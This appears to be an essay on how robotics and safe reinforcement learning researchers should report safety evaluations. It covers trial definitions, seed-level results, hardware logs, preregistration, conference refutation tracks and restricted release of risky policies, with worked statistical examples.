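Some researchers recommend writing a detailed definition of success before testing starts. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. Safety tests need the same care, because people could just as easily disagree about whether a light brush against a table counts as a collision. The person who designed the behaviour should write the definition and someone else should score the trials, because a second person is more likely to notice what the definition leaves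 out.

The team should also use the same starting positions for every policy, for example by laying a saved photograph over the live camera image to match them. It should alternate between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is running. The final report should give the number of trials, when they took place, the starting positions and a description of the failures.

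Recording the starting positions helped Kress-Gazit and colleagues interpret a failure in their own laboratory. A shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed in all eight trials from the same positions. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Without matched positions, the team could have blamed harder starting positions and missed the change in the room.

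They also use a list of yes-or-no questions for each trial, including whether the robot collided with anything. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy completed the task in only 4 of 23 trials but never collided. Another completed it in 11 of 17 trials and collided in two. A success rate alone would have hidden this difference. But the samples are too small to show that the first policy is safer, because 23 trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 12%, about the same as the second policy's observed rate.

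A program can answer some of these questions from sensor logs. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted a robot to push a bowl without touching the table, and wrote the rule as

$$\Box\big((\text{contact} > 100) \rightarrow (z > 0.25)\big).$$

The square means "at all times", and $z$ is the height of the robot's hand above the table. Whenever the contact sensor reads more than 100, the hand must be higher than 0.25. The program also calculates how close each trial came to breaking this rule. If the logs are published, a second team can apply the same definition, or change the threshold and check whether the conclusion still holds.

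### What each kind of claim needs

General checklists leave out much of what a reader needs to judge a safety claim. The table lists the records they omit and the failure each could expose.

| Claim | What to publish | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cost | Every training run with its seed, including failed runs | The team reported only its lucky runs, or an average hides one dangerous policy |
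| | Cost, reward and length of every test episode | Rare severe episodes, or a policy that is safe because it does nothing |
| | Number of settings tried for each method, with results | The team tuned its own method and neglected the baseline |
| | Exact simulator version, test layouts and cost limit | A change in physics or an easier task produced the gain |
| | Trained checkpoints and the rule for choosing them | The team picked the checkpoint that happened to test best |
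| Hardware | Number of trials and stopping rule, with a date before testing | The team stopped when the results looked good |
| | Definition of a violation and how the team detected it | Light or hidden contacts went uncounted |
| | Starting conditions and order of trials | One method faced easier positions or better light |
| | Uncut video and sensor logs of every trial | Scoring mistakes |
| | All failures, discarded trials and operator interventions | A person prevented the collisions |
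| Language-directed robots | Exact model version and test dates | The provider changed the model |
| | Complete prompts, images and sampling settings | A safety reminder in the prompt produced the result |
| | Every raw output, including empty ones | Server errors or selective scoring changed the ranking |
| | The judge's version and prompt, with a sample of human ratings | The judge was too lenient or too strict |

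A paper on a robot that follows spoken instructions may need all three groups, because it can make claims about the robot's choices, its simulated movements and its behaviour on hardware.

Tetteh and Fleming's driving study shows why episode-level results should include reward. On the hardest setting, their CLIP version had fewer catastrophes than the baseline, but 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cars that barely drove. Tetteh and Fleming also published results that went against their method. On the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Readers would have missed this increase if the paper had covered only the hardest setting.

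*WasserMan* (Belov, Erkhov et al., 2026) is an example of a thorough release. It is a simulated benchmark for underwater robot arms, with tasks such as turning a valve and opening a hatch. The team assigned fixed identifiers to the test protocol, simulated objects, code, demonstrations, trained policies and study records. They also kept the failed attempts and recorded forces and movements for each episode. They trained every method three times per task and always tested the final checkpoint.

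In WasserMan, three runs of the same method on a lever-pulling task succeeded in 13, 23 and 0 of 30 episodes, so a reader who saw only one of those checkpoints could badly misjudge the method. The force records showed that a simulated water current made the motors work harder to open the hatch, even though the success rate didn't change. WasserMan measures task completion rather than safety, and only in simulation, but the same format would work for collision data.

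Even when a paper identifies its simulator precisely, the simulator may not give identical results on every computer. In *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs*, Alt, Picklum and colleagues (2025) package a simulated robot with all its software in a container, a sealed environment that others can download. They write that the containers run identically on different hardware. Jiang and colleagues' audit of manipulation benchmarks suggests caution, because changing only the processor changed some of the outcomes. Authors should therefore name the processor and graphics card as well as the software.

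Researchers in other fields often use *preregistration*: they publish the hypothesis and the planned test before running it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted in 2025 that AI venues did not require this. A robotics team could preregister by publishing a dated page with the number of trials, the definition of a collision and the rule for ending the trials. It could still run extra trials later if it labelled them as such.

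### One paper before and after disclosure

Suppose a team publishes a paper claiming "our method halves violations". The team trained its method and a PPO-Lagrangian baseline from three seeds each, and reports an average simulated cost of 20 for the method and 40 for the baseline, against a limit of 25. It also ran 20 trials on a real arm and reports that collisions fell by half.

The simulated averages favour the new method, but the reader cannot tell how much the runs varied. The robot result is even less clear. If each method had 20 trials and collisions fell from 20 to 10, the evidence would be strong, with a p-value of about 0.0004. If they fell from 10 to 5, the p-value would be 0.19, and a fall from 2 to 1 would be no evidence. The 20 trials could also be the total for both methods. The reader can conclude only that the new method had better averages in this team's tests.

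Now suppose the authors supply the missing records.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Cost of each run | New method: 16, 20 and 24. Baseline: 22, 30 and 68 |
| Settings tried | 30 for the new method, one for the baseline |
| Reward in each episode | Both methods finish the task about equally often |
| Robot trials | Ten per method, with two collisions for the new method and four for the baseline |
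| Operator interventions | The operator stopped the arm just before contact in two more trials of the new method, and in none of the baseline's |

The rewards show that the new method isn't safe merely because it stands still. But much of the improvement depends on the baseline run with a cost of 68. Without that run, the baseline's average would be 26 and the reduction 23%. The run belongs in the results because it may reflect a real weakness of the baseline, but three runs cannot show how often such a result occurs. The exact permutation test described earlier gives a p-value of 0.10. The unequal tuning casts further doubt on the comparison.

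The robot trials give no good evidence that either method is safer. The reported counts, two collisions in ten trials for one method and four in ten for the other, give a p-value of 0.63. If the operator's interventions count as violations, each method has four, and the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The released code and simulator version also let a second team repeat the simulated comparison. Suppose the team tries the same number of settings for both methods, then trains each from ten new seeds. The average cost is now 33 for the baseline (standard deviation between seeds 14) and 21 for the new method (standard deviation 7). The difference is 12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 23.

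The reader can now conclude that the method probably lowers average cost in this simulator, by about a third on the best estimate. It is uncertain whether the method meets the limit of 25, because the interval for its average cost runs from 16 to 26. Nobody knows yet whether the method helps on the real arm. The team would need about 80 trials per method to detect a fall in the violation rate from 40% to 20%.

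The original claim was therefore partly right. The records available when the paper was written supported a more accurate claim, that the method lowered average cost in three simulated runs and that the robot trials were inconclusive.

### Computing costs and private robots

Requiring extra training runs favours rich laboratories, but most of the records in the table already exist when a team finishes its experiments. Tomilin and colleagues' main CRAX results, for example, come from about 246,000 test episodes. A file with the cost and reward of each episode would take a few megabytes, and NeurIPS allows 100 megabytes of supplementary material.

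A team that cannot afford more runs can make a narrower claim. Cost is a reasonable excuse for missing error bars in a paper that explores a new idea, but a poor one in a paper that says its method halves violations, because readers need the error bars to judge that claim. Some expensive work can still be reproduced. Pineau and colleagues point out that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the language model BERT within months of their release.

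Companies may be unable to share their code, data or robots because these are trade secrets. In 2019, many industry authors left code out of their first submission to NeurIPS, but most reported providing it by the final version. When data is private, Pineau and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a public dataset. Likewise, a robotics company could test its method in a public simulator or on a widely used robot arm. Others could then check the method, though not the company's own robot.

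Authors can also let others run a system without showing them the source code, as the 2015 proposal for R-articles allowed. A third-party site could go further by testing a policy on its own robots and publishing every trial, as the organisers of shared fleets such as RoboColosseum intend to do. A bad score might mean only that the policy doesn't transfer to the site's robots.

Good logs matter more when nobody else can use the robot. Alt and colleagues store sensor data and the robot's recorded reasons for its actions with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Editing the file later changes the code, so the edit can be detected. The hash does not guarantee that the original log was complete or accurate.

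### Reviewers' time and a track for refutations

Reviewers have little time to examine any of this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions that year and that reviewers have only a few weeks to find flaws. They argue that conferences should accept that some bad papers will get through, and should create a "Refutations and Critiques" track to correct them afterwards.

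Schaeffer and colleagues base their case on how the field handles criticism now. The large machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can correct or withdraw a paper after acceptance. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their claims, or say nothing. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He described the problem on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value one. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal.

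Under their proposal, critics would submit papers to the conference, and the authors under criticism could take part in the review. The track would accept failed reproductions, as well as papers that show how a reproducible number supports a misleading conclusion, such as a safety gain that disappears once someone tunes the baseline. A public refutation can damage an author's reputation, so a hearing for both sides is better than an argument on social media. The authors' role would need limits, however, because they have an interest in blocking the critique.

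NeurIPS adopted part of this idea in 2026, when it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says this is the first time the challenge has had a dedicated place at a major machine learning conference. The track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Three of the researchers behind the refutations proposal won an award there for a critique of min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

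The new track is still narrower than the proposal. A paper must first pass review at a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and doesn't appear in the conference's proceedings. The original study must also date from 2025 or later, so a new test of an older method such as CPO or Sauté would not qualify on its own, even though researchers still use both as baselines.

AI code auditors such as AuditOwl can save reviewers time before publication, although they miss some problems. They could also check that a paper has all the records in the table and recalculate its averages. Reviewers could then focus on questions that need judgement, such as whether the definition of a collision is sensible.

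### Misuse of released policies

Some policies could be dangerous if released. NeurIPS asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. The risk of deliberate misuse is low for a policy that can only plug in a USB connector and higher for a general model that follows any instruction. Accidents are also possible if another laboratory runs a policy on a stronger arm or without the original safety filter.

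These risks are a reason to restrict some checkpoints, but seldom to withhold the number of trials, the cost of each run or the list of interventions. Authors could give a risky policy's checkpoint to a test site or to researchers who apply for access. An independent body should choose those researchers, because authors might otherwise approve only friendly ones.

If a team publishes every prompt from a test of language-directed robots, later models may train on them. The team could instead publish most of the prompts and leave the rest with a third party, which would run new models on the hidden ones.

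### Making a checklist hard to fill in by rote

A busy author can tick "yes" on a checklist without checking anything. In 2019, authors said that 97% of submissions contained a clear description of the method, but nobody verified the answers. The current NeurIPS checklist has the same weakness, though it asks authors who answer "yes" to point to the relevant section.

Conferences could ask authors for data files instead of checklist answers. If authors had to upload one row per episode or robot trial, a program could count the seeds, recalculate the average and flag missing trials. Authors could still invent data, but they would have to do so deliberately, whereas they might tick the wrong box on a checklist through carelessness.

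Video makes hardware records easier to check. Suppose a paper reports 20 trials, five of them scored wrongly. A reviewer who watches two randomly chosen trials has a 45% chance of finding at least one mistake. Watching five raises the chance to 81% and takes only two and a half minutes if each trial lasts 30 seconds.
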